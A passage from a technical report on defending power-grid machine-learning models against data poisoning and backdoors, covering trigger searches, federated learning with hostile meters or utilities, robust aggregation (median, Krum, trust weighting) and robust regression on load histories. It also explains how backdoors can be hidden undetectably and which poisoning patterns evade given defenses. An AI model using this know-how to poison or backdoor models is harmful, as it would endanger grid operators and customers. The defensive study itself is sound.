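If the training data is available, the reviewer can start by counting labels, which would probably have exposed the 10% attack on the fault locator. For a forecaster, the reviewer can search the history for an unusual shape that repeats. One year of hourly data with insertions at 3% of time stamps would contain about 260 copies. An anomaly detector that examines one stretch at a time may miss each copy, while a search across the whole year is more likely to find the repetition. The search would work less well against an attacker who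 uses ordinary daily patterns.

A reviewer who has only the finished model can look for small changes that push many different examples toward the same answer. A program searches for the smallest such change for each of the fault locator's 87 answers. If most answers require changing 20 input values but "location 1" requires changing only one, the model may have a backdoor.

The number of possible triggers limits this test. A model with 68 inputs has 2,278 pairs of inputs and more than 10 million sets of five, and the size of each change can vary too. A search program can use the model's parameters to avoid trying every combination, but it may miss a kind of trigger that the program's designers didn't expect.

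Forecasting models are harder to search for triggers than classifiers because an attacker could have chosen any of infinitely many shapes for the forecast. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) found that defenses for classifiers were ineffective on models with continuous outputs for this reason, and proposed a new test, but only for models that take images. Checking live inputs for triggers has not worked well either. *TimeGuard* compared thirteen defenses, and the three that check forecasting models' live inputs scored between 0.30 and 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5.

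Comparing the model with a trusted source of answers may be more useful. *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression* (2021) proposes this for models that approximate a slower calculation, which it calls an "oracle". For a fault locator, the oracle could be a simulation of the grid. The reviewer generates many possible faults, including unusual ones, and examines the cases where the model and the simulation disagree most.

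A load forecast can't be checked against the actual load when it is made. But the utility can train a simple model on separately checked data and run it alongside the purchased one. If their forecasts usually differ by about 15 MW and one afternoon they differ by 120 MW, staff should save the inputs before investigating. The cause may be a holiday that one model forecasts badly. If it is a trigger, the saved inputs will contain it, and staff can add the same pattern to inputs from other days to see whether the false forecast returns.

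The reviewer should also check how well the test works by planting known, harmless triggers in isolated copies of a similar model and counting how many the test finds. Suppose one purchased model in 100 has a backdoor, and the test wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If the test finds 90% of backdoors, a negative result lowers the chance that a given model has one from 1% to about 0.1%. If it finds only 20%, the chance falls only to about 0.8%. Even a high detection rate applies only to triggers like those the reviewer planted.

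A buyer might also continue training the delivered model on clean data to try to erase any backdoor. Xiang and colleagues tried this on three datasets. The extra training removed between 29% and 65% of BadTime's effect when the clean data equaled 10% of the original training set, and between 86% and 95% when it equaled 50%. The error on untouched inputs stayed close to a clean model's each time, so the buyer couldn't have used an accuracy test to find out how much of the backdoor was left.

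Testing also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that someone who trains a model can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find, under standard assumptions in cryptography. In one version, the model gives the attacker's answer only if the input carries a valid digital signature, which nobody without the secret key can realistically produce. Another version, for one family of models, stays hidden even from a buyer who can inspect the parameters and training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this second version was weak, because someone without the key could change the model's answers just as effectively, and it describes a much stronger version.

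These results apply mainly to purchased models, because the attacker must control the training process or the finished model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through data alone lack this cryptographic protection, though they can still be very hard to find. A utility that controls its own training code and random numbers has ruled out the cryptographic kind. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) proves that a defender can remove a backdoor without finding it under certain assumptions about the data, which a utility would have to check for its own grid.

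A clean test report from a vendor is therefore weak evidence on its own. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on hidden triggers, describes how the program began with detection and later focused more on limiting the damage. It recommends using several defenses together. On a grid, one defense could be to require a person to compare a forecast with the utility's own simple model before the forecast can change the generation schedule by more than a set amount. The simple model is unlikely to respond to the same trigger.

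## Training jointly across meters and utilities when a participant may be hostile

The checks described so far assume that a utility can examine all the training data, but in federated learning it can examine only its own share. The participants, which may be household meters or utilities, keep their records and send model updates to a coordinator. A hostile participant can falsify its own records without breaking into anyone else's database. It can also alter the update after training, which the literature calls model poisoning. In both cases the coordinator receives only the update, a list of numbers, and must decide how much to trust it.

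### A round of federated learning

At the start of each round, the coordinator sends every participant the shared model's current parameters. Each participant trains the model further on its own records and returns the new parameters or just the changes. The coordinator combines what it receives, and the next round starts from the result.

The usual aggregation rule is federated averaging. If participant $k$ has $n_k$ records and returns the parameters $w_k$, the new shared parameters are

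$$w = \frac{\sum_k n_k w_k}{\sum_k n_k}.$$

Suppose a coordinator averages parameters from two utilities, weighting each by its number of records. If one utility has 3,000 records and returns 2.0 for a parameter, and the other has 1,000 and returns 4.0, the weighted average is 2.5. If the smaller utility falsely reported 9,000 records, the average would rise to 3.5, so the coordinator should verify the counts. Some schemes avoid this problem by giving every participant the same weight.

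Privacy is a common reason to train this way, because frequent meter readings can show when a house is empty. Briggs, Fan and Andras (2022) wrote *Federated Learning for Short-Term Residential Load Forecasting* with privacy-conscious customers in mind. Zhang, Rath and colleagues (2024) write in *Federated Learning for Smart Grid* that owners of solar plants and other small generators may also withhold data, because it could help someone attack their equipment or because they don't trust the utility.

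A participant may also have too little data to train a model alone. A small utility might have only a few line faults a year, far too few to train a fault locator. Wang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found in *A federated LSTM network for load forecasting using multi-source data* that a load forecaster trained jointly across several regions was more accurate than models trained in each region alone.

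It is unclear whether any utility relies on federated learning in daily operation. Zhang and colleagues see a significant gap between the research and its practical use on grids. Wang and colleagues include employees of State Grid Hebei, a Chinese utility, so at least one utility has studied the method, but that doesn't show that the utility uses it for forecasting. Researchers usually simulate the participants by dividing a stored dataset among them.

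### Thousands of meters or five utilities

One dishonest household among 1,000 meters is 0.1% of the participants, while one dishonest utility among five is 20%. A defense that is adequate for training across meters can therefore be useless for training across utilities.

*Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020), a survey that does not use grid data, describes a test in which the coordinator picked ten of 1,000 participants at random for each round. A lone attacker trying to make a classifier mistake 4s for 7s had very little effect, and only for a few rounds after being picked. The attack succeeded when 100 participants (10%) worked together. With that many attackers, at least one is in about 65% of rounds ($1-0.9^{10}$), so the shared model has little time to recover.

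Picking participants at random for each round can also give attackers a temporary majority. If 30% of all participants are hostile and ten are picked each round, attackers will make up six or more of the ten in about one round in 20. Picking more participants each round makes this much rarer.

Taking over 10% of a utility's meters one at a time would be slow, although the FBI found that about 10% of the meters in the Puerto Rico spot check had been altered. Identical meters have the same weaknesses. An intruder who gains control of the system that sends out their software could control all 1,000 meters at once, and the coordinator would in effect have a single participant.

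Meters may also depend on each other to deliver their updates. *Electrical Load Forecasting over Multihop Smart Metering Networks with Federated Learning* (Rahman, Moriano and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which meters relay their neighbors' updates to the utility's server. Unless each meter signs its own update, a hostile meter near the server could alter every update it relays.

### One hostile household in each pair

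In *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026) measured how much a hostile household harms the others. They used half-hourly readings from 20 Australian households, from July 2010 to June 2013, to forecast load, solar output and net demand (load minus solar). They divided the households into ten random pairs, made one member of each pair hostile and ran three rounds of training.

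A pair with one hostile member is an extreme case, because the attacker's parameters make up half of every average and there is no third member to compare against. Sievers and colleagues chose pairs as a stress test.

The hostile household altered its energy readings at every time step, either randomly or using a neural network that learned which changes would most increase the error of a similar forecasting model. The largest changes were 0.9 on the rescaled data. If the scale ran from 0 to 1, as is common, that is almost the full range. Anyone who plotted the readings would notice changes that large, but in federated learning only the attacker sees the readings.

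The learned changes raised the honest households' root mean squared error by 131% for solar and 46% for load, compared with 41% and 20% for random changes. The error probably rose more for solar because solar output follows a similar pattern at every house, so changes that make one model less accurate do the same to the others.

The results for net demand are less consistent. Learned changes of up to 0.6 raised the error by 49%, but changes of up to 0.9 raised it by only 27%. With just 20 households and one random grouping, chance may have strongly affected some of the figures.

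Sievers and colleagues also tested a backdoor tied to the time of day. The attacker altered only the readings between 10:30 and 12:30, which raised the honest households' solar error in that window by up to 48% and their load error by 9%.

This attack differs from the backdoors in centrally trained models because its trigger is the time of day. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with live inputs, since the trigger occurs every day, but a utility that measures its forecast error by hour can also find the backdoor much more easily. The solar attack was also poorly hidden because it raised the error by 25% in the rest of the day, while the load attack raised the error outside its window by only 2%.

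The table shows how three defenses, separately and combined, changed the honest households' error under the learned attacks. Each figure is relative to pairs without an attacker. The last column covers a repeat of the midday attack, which raised the undefended error by 45% instead of 48%.

| Defense | Load | Solar | Net demand | Solar, midday attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +46% | +131% | +27% | +45% |
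| Clusters of five | +1% | +35% | +9% | +14% |
| Weighted aggregation | +4% | +2% | +4% | +10% |
| Local retraining | −11% | −2% | −13% | 0% |
| All three | −17% | +1% | −18% | +1% |

Larger clusters helped a great deal, but each still had only one attacker, so the number of hostile households fell from ten to four. If all ten had remained, the clusters of five would have averaged 2.5 attackers each, and half the households would still have been hostile. The result shows the benefit of having fewer attackers per honest member, which a utility can't achieve just by merging clusters.

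Weighted aggregation gives less influence to members whose models perform badly on validation data. It worked well against the learned changes but poorly against random ones, which still raised the load error by 17%, compared with 20% without a defense. It also failed to reduce the midday attack on load. Sievers and colleagues say in one passage that the weights are based on a trusted validation set, and in another that they are based on each member's local validation loss. This difference matters to a utility because a hostile member can report a false loss. The coordinator should calculate the loss itself, using its own data.

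In local retraining, each honest household kept training the finished model on its own data, for up to 50 passes. The retrained models beat even the unattacked joint model in most cases. However, the comparison doesn't include a model that a household trained alone. After so much retraining, the joint model may have contributed very little, in which case the household could have avoided the attack by not taking part.

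Retraining also works better against the midday attack than against a rare trigger. Each household's history contains thousands of genuine middays, which correct the false pattern, but no examples of a trigger that has never occurred there.

### More local training between rounds

*Rethinking Federated Learning* (Manzoor, Shabiar and colleagues, 2024) tested a less resource-intensive defense, training longer on local data and averaging less often. The study divided hourly load data from the US grid operator PJM among ten participants. One participant flipped the sign of some of its model parameters before returning them. Without an attack, the participants' average MAPE was 1.4%.

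The participants always made about 1,000 passes through their data in total, but the number of passes between rounds varied.

| Local passes per round | Rounds | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 92.3% |
| 2 | 500 | 68.1% |
| 5 | 200 | 22.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 4.3% |

One attacker in ten may do so much harm because reversing the sign of its parameters shrinks the average toward zero. If all ten participants have the same value $w$ for a parameter and one of them returns $-w$, the average is $0.8w$. After three rounds without correction, it is about half of $w$. Local training pushes the parameter back toward its proper value, but a single pass may not be enough. A model whose parameters have shrunk this way may forecast almost no load, which would produce an error close to 100%.

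Manzoor and colleagues say the improvement occurs both because the attacker has fewer chances to interfere and because longer training on honest data makes the local models forget the false parameters. Their results support the second explanation better. In a separate run with two local passes per round, 100 rounds produced an error of 92.2%, while the table lists 68.1% for 500 rounds. If the number of chances mattered most, the 100-round run should have had the lower error.

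Even the best result, 4.3%, is three times the error without an attack. Sievers and colleagues used only three rounds and still saw large errors, so infrequent averaging does not give enough protection when half the members are hostile. Averaging less often does reduce communication; in Manzoor and colleagues' experiment, each participant exchanged a tenth as much data over 100 rounds as over 1,000.

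### Aggregation rules that resist extreme updates

A robust aggregation rule limits how far a few unusual updates can move the shared model. Suppose five members each return a value for the parameter that determines how much a forecast of net demand falls on a sunny afternoon. Four honest members return 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a hostile one returns 5.0. The mean is 1.8, well above any honest value, while the median is 1.0. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 1.03.

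Now suppose the fifth member is honest and returns 2.0 because its customers have a lot of rooftop solar. The median and trimmed mean don't change. They discard its truthful update just as they discarded the false one, and will do so in every round, so the shared model will overestimate that member's net demand on sunny afternoons.

| Rule | Hostile fifth member returns 5.0 | Honest fifth member returns 2.0 |
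|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trust-weighted mean | 1.10 | 1.06 |

Krum looks for the update that is closest to its neighbors. With $n$ members, of which the coordinator expects at most $f$ to be hostile, it gives update $i$ the score

$$S_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ other updates nearest to it. The update with the lowest score becomes the new shared model. In the example, $n=5$ and $f=1$, so each score uses the two nearest updates. The score is 0.01 for each update of 1.0, 0.02 for 0.9 and 1.1, and 31.21 for 5.0. Krum chooses 1.0 and ignores the other members' updates, including honest ones.

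To compute the trust-weighted mean, the coordinator tests each returned model on a trusted reference set. In this example, a model's weight is one divided by its error. Four members have errors of 5% and weights of 20. The hostile member's error is 50%, so its weight is 2. If the reference set contains few solar homes, the honest fifth member might have an error of 20% and a weight of only 5. With a more representative set, its error might also be 5%, and the trust-weighted mean would be 1.2, the same as the plain mean. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning for Residential Short-Term Load Forecasting* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method, FLTrust, in which the server uses a small clean dataset to give each update a trust score.

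According to Zhang and colleagues, many defenses work only if fewer than half of the participants are hostile. The exact limit depends on the aggregation rule and the number of members. For the median and trimmed mean, the table shows how many hostile members a cluster can have before they can push the result outside the range of the honest updates. For Krum, it uses the standard condition that $n$, the number of members, must exceed $2f+2$, where $f$ is the number of hostile members.

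| Members | Trimmed mean, dropping 20% at each end | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 499 | 498 |

None of these rules can help a cluster of two, where the median equals the mean. Staying below the limit doesn't guarantee an accurate model. If honest updates range from 0.5 to 2.0, attackers can still bias the result within that range, and more diverse members make the range wider.

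Trust weighting has no fixed limit on the number of hostile members because the coordinator judges each update against its own reference data instead of against the majority. If three of the five members returned 5.0 and the two honest ones returned 1.0, the weights above would give 1.52, compared with 3.4 for the plain mean. But the method depends on the quality of the reference set. *Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack Against Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Zhang and Sikdar, 2025) points out that the coordinator may not have one. A model with a backdoor can also score well on clean data and keep its full weight.

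The median and trimmed mean are also calculated separately for each parameter, and Zhang and Sikdar warn that an update can look normal in every parameter while the combination does harm. They propose treating each member's parameters as a vector, dropping the longest and shortest vectors, and averaging the rest. This works well against attackers who enlarge their updates, but it would miss the sign flips that Manzoor and colleagues tested, since changing a number's sign leaves the vector's length unchanged. Zhang and Sikdar also designed an attack whose updates resembled honest ones closely enough to get past this rule more often than earlier attacks did.

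Two 2022 studies of load forecasting took other approaches. Sievers and colleagues report that Qureshi, Kim and colleagues substantially reduced a joint forecaster's accuracy by flipping signs or adding noise, then recovered much of the robustness with spectral clustering, which links similar updates and separates groups with weak links between them. The coordinator still has to decide which group is hostile, and if it assumes the smaller one is, it could again mistake an honest but isolated solar-heavy member for an attacker.

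Husnoo, Anwar and colleagues had each participant send only the sign of its gradient, meaning whether each parameter should rise or fall. A participant with a large gradient then has no more influence than one with a small gradient. Sievers and colleagues note that such compression doesn't stop a compromised participant from sending false updates, but it does limit their size.

If the coordinator takes a majority vote on the signs, the number of attackers needed to reverse the result depends on how much the honest members agree. If all 100 honest members vote for an increase, it takes 101 attackers. If they split 60 to 40, it takes 21, or 17% of the 121 votes.

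### Joint theft detection

Honest utilities can send very different updates to a theft-detection model because they have different customers and inspection policies. *Towards Secure and Scalable Energy Theft Detection* (2026) divides a set of State Grid customer records among simulated participants. In one version, two participants have almost the same share of thieves, about 8%. In another, the shares differ, and the participants' updates conflict even though nobody is attacking. A robust rule tuned on the even split could therefore reject honest participants when the utilities are less alike.

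In *Securing One-Class Federated Learning Classifiers Against Trojan Attacks in Smart Grid* (2025), Bondok, Badr and colleagues studied detectors that learn only from consumption data presumed honest. Hostile participants trained their local models on specially made low-consumption data so that the shared detector would later accept certain false readings as normal. This is harder to stop without labels because the coordinator has no confirmed thefts to test the update on.

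One of their defenses compares the last layer of each participant's model with the median across participants, then updates the shared model from a participant close to that median. Like Krum, it relies on an honest majority and may ignore unusual customers. The other tries to make the finished model unlearn the attacker's data.

The coordinator can also judge participants by their record. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (2026) trains attack detectors across microgrids, which are small networks that can disconnect from the main grid. It gives less weight to participants whose detectors miss attacks or repeatedly raise false alarms. Penalizing false alarms is useful because each one may lead a microgrid to disconnect unnecessarily. But a participant could behave well for months to build up its weight, so the coordinator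 should cap every participant's weight.

### Hiding updates and inspecting them

Robust rules require the coordinator to see each update, which weakens the privacy that federated learning is supposed to provide. Dong and colleagues show that someone with access to a household's gradients can accurately reconstruct its load data after only ten steps of calculation.

To prevent this, they use secure aggregation, which reveals the total of the updates but not the individual values. Suppose three members want to add the numbers 4, 6 and 5. Each hides its number in a straight line, such as $4+3x$, $6+x$ and $5+2x$, and sends the line's values at $x=1$, 2 and 3 to three separate servers, one value to each.

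| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member with 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Member with 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Member with 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 21 | 27 | 33 |

Server 1 receives 7 from every member, which reveals nothing about their numbers. The totals lie on the line $15+6x$, so the three servers can combine them to calculate the sum, 15. Real systems use the same idea with arithmetic that makes the shares look random. Dong and colleagues recommend that organizations with conflicting interests run the servers, because servers that pool their shares can recover each member's number.

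At least three members have to take part, because with only two, each can subtract its own update from the total and learn the other's. A cluster of two therefore has poor protection against both poisoning and spying.

Homomorphic encryption also hides the updates, because it lets the coordinator add them without decrypting them. Wang and colleagues found that longer encryption keys had little effect on forecast accuracy but made training significantly slower.

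Encryption hides false updates along with honest ones, and so hides the attacker. In the five-member example, the coordinator would see a total of 9.0 and could not tell whether one member returned 5.0 or all five returned 1.8.

Several methods try to keep updates private while still allowing them to be inspected. The servers can compare the hidden values and reveal only the median or trimmed mean. Dong and colleagues explain that comparisons need much more communication between servers than addition, which could be a serious obstacle for a model with many parameters. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), a paper about water systems, reports that other researchers have developed cryptographic tests for encrypted updates.

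A simpler compromise is to hide members within groups. The coordinator sees only the average of each group and takes the median of those averages. With 1,000 meters in groups of 20, a few attackers can spoil only a few of the 50 groups. But the method tolerates far fewer attackers than an ordinary median. If 1% of the meters are hostile, about 82% of groups have no attacker, but if 10% are hostile, only 12% do. Groups of five would raise that to 59%, but each household would have fewer others to hide among.

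Dong and colleagues propose removing the central server. Instead, randomly selected, changing sets of participants exchange updates with their neighbors, while secure aggregation hides the individual values. Dong and colleagues argue that random selection prevents an attacker's influence from building up over many rounds. This claim seems too strong, because random selection makes each attacker appear less often but doesn't change the average share of attackers in each set. It is also less clear who would hold the trusted reference set without a coordinator.

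A small group of utilities training a model together may be able to avoid much of this conflict. An update trained on the total load of 500,000 customers should reveal little about any one household. The utilities may still want to keep commercial information from each other, but they could let an independent auditor inspect their updates under contract, which would be hard to arrange among thousands of households.

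### Setting up a joint training scheme

Organizers should settle who can join before they choose an aggregation rule. Manzoor and colleagues mention attacks in which one person creates many fake participants, which could turn a tiny minority into a majority. A meter scheme can prevent this by issuing one credential per installed meter. A utility scheme can require each member to keep the exact data and settings it used in every round. An auditor can then repeat the training and check that it produces the same update, apart from small numerical differences.

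That audit would expose a member that altered its parameters after training, but not one that trained honestly on false readings. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* points out that existing robust rules check only the updates, not the data behind them. Each utility should therefore run the feeder comparison on its own data before joining a round, and the auditor should repeat it for a random sample of feeders.

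Next, the organizers choose the size and membership of each cluster. Krum needs at least five members to tolerate one attacker. Grouping similar members makes honest updates easier to recognize, but it can leave the clusters too small. If only four of 20 members have a lot of solar, a separate cluster for them can resist one attacker by using the median, but Krum's guarantee does not apply. A hostile member might also imitate the solar homes to get into their cluster.

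With thousands of meters, a trimmed mean is a reasonable starting point if the share it drops at each end is at least as large as the share of meters an attacker could plausibly control. With five utilities, the coordinator can calculate both the mean and the median and investigate when they diverge, as in the earlier example, where the mean was 1.8 and the median was 1.0. The coordinator can phone the utility responsible, which may have an innocent explanation such as a large new solar farm. It can also move the shared model only part of the way toward each new average, which gives staff more time to react.

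The coordinator also needs a trusted reference set, perhaps from volunteers who have had their meters tested by inspectors. It should include homes with solar panels, electric cars and electric heating, or the coordinator will penalize members that have many such customers. Even if encryption hides the individual updates, the coordinator can test the combined model after every round and return to the previous version if the error jumps. Measuring the error separately for each hour would help expose an attack like the midday one.

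Local retraining is the last step, after which each member should compare the retrained joint model with one it trained alone. If the member's own model has an error of 6.0% and the joint model has 5.9%, the gain hardly justifies relying on data that the member can't check. An improvement to 4% might be worth the risk, especially for a member with little data of its own, although that member also has the least data for correcting a poisoned model.

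## Cleaning training data and fitting models that tolerate bad records

Data sanitization means finding suspect records and removing, correcting or down-weighting them before or during training. A utility that holds its whole training table can do this record by record, but a federated coordinator can't. Each method relies on an assumption about the data, and an attacker who knows which method a utility uses can try to violate that assumption.

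| Method | What it does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier removal | Deletes records far from the rest | False records look unusual |
| Comparison with predictions | Flags records that a model predicts badly | The model learned from mostly good data |
| Reference-set testing | Deletes records whose removal improves results on a trusted reference set | The reference set covers the conditions that matter |
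| Robust regression | Gives records with large errors less influence | Honest records outnumber false ones that agree with each other |
| Trimmed fitting | Fits only the records that agree best with the model | The utility can estimate how many records are false |
| Adversarial training | Adds altered inputs paired with the original answers | The original answers are true |

### Refitting the load example

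In the earlier load forecasting example, with loads of 1,000 MW at 20°C, lowering ten of the 50 loads at 30°C from 1,200 to 1,080 MW cut the least-squares forecast for 35°C from 1,300 to 1,264 MW. Least absolute deviations, also known as L1 regression, instead chooses the line that minimizes

$$\sum_i |y_i - a - b x_i|.$$

With only two temperatures, the best line passes through the median load at each. Forty of the 50 loads at 30°C are still 1,200 MW, so the median is 1,200 MW and the forecast returns to 1,300 MW. The size of the changes doesn't matter as long as the attacker alters fewer than half of the records at each temperature.

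The protection ends abruptly beyond that point. If the attacker lowers 26 of the 50 loads at 30°C by 120 MW, the median drops to 1,080 MW and the forecast for 35°C falls to 1,120 MW. Least squares would have given 1,206 MW, so the robust method is now less accurate than the ordinary one. The robust method also fails if the attacker lowers all 50 loads by 24 MW, in which case both methods forecast 1,264 MW.

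The robust fit removes less of the error on real data, because loads vary even at the same temperature. Suppose the unaltered loads at 30°C follow a bell curve around 1,200 MW with a standard deviation of 50 MW, and the attacker again lowers ten of the 50 loads by 120 MW. Nearly all the altered loads are then below the median, which drops by about 15 MW. The forecast for 35°C is about 23 MW too low, compared with 36 MW for least squares, so the robust fit removes only about a third of the error.

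Errors in neighboring hours also tend to have the same sign. If 20 of the 50 hot hours come from a holiday week when factories were closed, their loads are already low. The attacker then has to lower only six more to make most of the 50 loads low.

A load model with many variables gives an attacker many small groups of records to target. The standard benchmark has 289 variables, including a separate adjustment for each hour of each weekday. Two years contain about 104 Mondays, so an attacker who alters the 5 p.m. load on 53 of them controls most of the records used to fit the Monday 5 p.m. adjustment while changing only 0.3% of the history.

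### Robust regression on load histories

*Robust regression models for load forecasting* (Hong, 2018) describes three robust versions of the benchmark model, which Hong built with Jian Luo and Shu-Cherng Fang. Two of them fit the model repeatedly, each time giving less weight to records with large errors. The third uses least absolute deviations (L1) and was the most accurate under attack. Hong found no ready-made software for an L1 model with hundreds of parameters, so the team wrote the fit as a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem.

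Luo and colleagues later compared one of the reweighted models and the L1 model with ordinary least squares and a new weighted form of support vector regression. The table gives the MAPE on unaltered data from the following year. The increases are averages, while the reductions are the same for every altered hour.

| Hours altered | Change to those hours | Least squares | Reweighted | Least absolute deviations | Weighted support vector |
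|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.22% | 5.30% | 5.33% | 5.38% |
| 5% | Up 200% | 9.96% | 5.29% | 5.27% | 5.24% |
| 40% | Up 50% | 17.41% | 5.23% | 5.19% | 5.27% |
| 50% | Up 50% | 22.66% | 10.44% | 5.97% | 5.60% |
| 60% | Up 50% | 27.36% | 21.93% | 10.35% | 5.81% |
| 70% | Up 50% | 32.52% | 29.19% | 20.56% | 9.58% |
| 40% | Down 10% | 6.97% | 6.97% | 6.64% | 6.37% |
| 40% | Down 50% | 20.93% | 20.37% | 8.05% | 6.22% |

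With untouched data, least absolute deviations lowered accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points for the total load and by 0.02 points on average over 18 individual zones. That loss is small given that the method protects almost completely against a few large errors, which a faulty meter or a wrong scaling factor also produces.

L1 regression helps less against small changes. It recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy when the attack lowered 40% of loads by 10%. This is expected from the noisy version of the worked example, because a 10% cut is not much larger than the model's ordinary error.

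The reweighted model handled random increases in 40% of hours very well but gave almost no protection when the attack halved the load in the same share of hours. This is probably because reweighting starts from an ordinary fit, which is about 20% too low when 40% of loads are cut in half. Honest loads are then above the fit by 20% of the true load and false ones are below it by 30%, so neither group is far enough from the fit to lose much weight.

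The weighted support vector method starts from an L1 fit instead. Let $\gamma_i$ be the size of record $i$'s error in that fit, $\tilde\gamma$ the median of those sizes and $M$ the median distance of the sizes from $\tilde\gamma$. The record's weight is

$$\beta_i = e^{-|\gamma_i-\tilde\gamma|/M}.$$

A record $3M$ from the median gets a weight of 5%. But by the definition of $M$, half of all records are at least $M$ away and get a weight of 37% or less, even if nobody has tampered with the data. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some good records may get low weights.

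This method's success with 70% of hours altered depends on how much the false records differ from each other. In a further test, Luo and colleagues kept the average increase at 50% but varied the spread. The weighted method's error was 6.6% when the standard deviation was 150 percentage points and 28.3% when it was 25 points. They explain that a wide spread lowers some loads as well as raising others, so the changes partly cancel. An attacker has no reason to vary the changes that much, so a utility that tests a robust method should include attacks that change every chosen hour by the same percentage.

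The methods ranked similarly on New England data. Under the attack that gave least squares an error of 19% for the whole region, L1 regression had an error of 9.4% and the weighted method 4.9%.

Regression with the Huber loss described earlier usually reduces a record's weight once its error exceeds 1.345 standard deviations. Jiao and colleagues replaced this fixed cutoff with a percentile, so the fit always down-weights a chosen share of records. This improved accuracy considerably when the attack altered many loads by large amounts, but less when the attack lowered loads. The method still requires someone to choose the percentile.

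### Fitting only the records that agree

Trimmed fitting gives the worst-fitting records no weight at all. The program chooses a set $S$ of $m$ records, together with the line that fits them best:

$$\min_{a,b,\;|S|=m}\; \sum_{i\in S}(y_i-a-bx_i)^2.$$

In 2018, Jagielski and colleagues proposed an algorithm of this kind, called TRIM, to defend regression models against poisoning. It fits a model, keeps the $m$ records with the smallest errors, refits the model to those records, and repeats until the result stops changing.

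In the worked example without noise, the initial least-squares fit misses the genuine 30°C loads by 24 MW and the ten false ones by 96 MW. If the utility keeps 90 records, the program drops the ten false ones and the next fit forecasts 1,300 MW for 35°C. If it keeps 95, five false records remain and the forecast is 1,280 MW. If it keeps 80, the first pass also drops ten genuine records, all from hot hours, because the false loads pulled the fitted line away from them. Later passes may restore them, but ten genuine records will always be missing.

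The result therefore depends on a number that the utility doesn't know. Later work on load forecasting tried to estimate it from the data. Jiao, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Cyberattack-resilient load forecasting with adaptive robust regression*, trim records according to their errors. VandenHeuvel, Wu and Wang (2023), in *Robust regression for electricity demand forecasting against cyberattacks*, found that methods that adapt their settings to the data generally performed much better than those with fixed settings. They describe the main difficulty as removing as many outliers as possible while keeping enough clean data for the regression.

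A utility can also use a trusted reference set to decide which records to remove. It drops one block of records, retrains the model and checks whether the error on the reference set falls. Suppose the reference set contains verified 30°C hours, and the line fitted to the poisoned data misses them by 24 MW. Dropping the ten false records reduces the error to zero, while dropping ten genuine records from hot hours raises it to 30 MW. If the reference set contains only 20°C hours, the error is zero in every case, so the utility can't use it to identify the false records.

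A search found no published test of this method on grid data. Smaller blocks require more retraining: dropping one month at a time from a three-year history takes 36 retrainings, while dropping one hour at a time takes more than 26,000. Months are a sensible starting size for a load history, and staff can then divide a suspicious month into days.

### Finding long runs of false loads

Many outlier checks flag a single value that jumps away from its neighbors. If an attacker lowers the values for 20 consecutive hours by the same percentage, only the edges of the run show a jump. Yue and colleagues designed a method for such runs. It replaces the values flagged at the edges with forecasts, which makes the next false values the new edges. It repeats the check and replacement until it finds no more anomalies.

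*Assess the Impact and Evaluate the Response to Cybersecurity Issues (AIERCI)* (Yue, 2018) reports results from 500 simulated samples. The attack sizes are parameter ranges such as 0.1 to 0.2, which probably means load changes of 10 to 20%. The table shows the more sensitive of two settings.

| Size of change | False values missed | Good values flagged | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 62.5% | 2.1% | 1.84% |
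| 10–20% | 30.8% | 3.0% | 2.14% |
| 20–30% | 6.9% | 3.1% | 2.00% |
| 30–40% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 1.94% |
| 40–50% | 1.5% | 4.7% | 1.86% |

This is much better than a simple check for sudden bends in the load curve, which missed 98.5% of the changes of 10–20%. The less sensitive setting flagged only half as many good values at that size but missed 45.5% of the false ones. An attacker would do best with changes of moderate size. MAPE was highest for changes of 10–20%, probably because smaller changes do little harm and the method catches most of the larger ones.

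If the forecasting model that supplies replacement values learned from a poisoned history, its forecasts may put the same bias back into the data. A change that grows slowly would probably also be harder to find, since it has no abrupt jump.

### Neural networks that filter or practice on bad data

Moradzadeh, Mohammadpourfard and colleagues (2022), in *Electric load forecasting under False Data Injection Attacks using deep learning*, combined an autoencoder with two other kinds of neural network to forecast loads from an hour to a week ahead, using data from the distribution network of Tabriz, Iran. Their model was more accurate than the other methods they compared, both with ordinary noise and under a false data injection attack designed to escape detection.

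An autoencoder keeps common patterns and loses rare ones, so it can learn a false pattern that appears often enough in the training data. Consistent falsification would therefore be a harder test than the random false labels that the theft-detector ensemble tolerated.

Adversarial training exposes a model to bad inputs during training. Tang and colleagues multiplied randomly chosen input loads by random factors, kept the true loads as the targets, and trained their network on both the altered and the clean data. This keeps the network from relying too heavily on any single reading, which is useful against run-time manipulation.

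Adversarial training is only a partial defense against poisoning. It may reduce the harm from false inputs, but a falsified day is also the target output in one training record, and the network learns that false target like any other.

### Thirteen defenses against backdoors in forecasters

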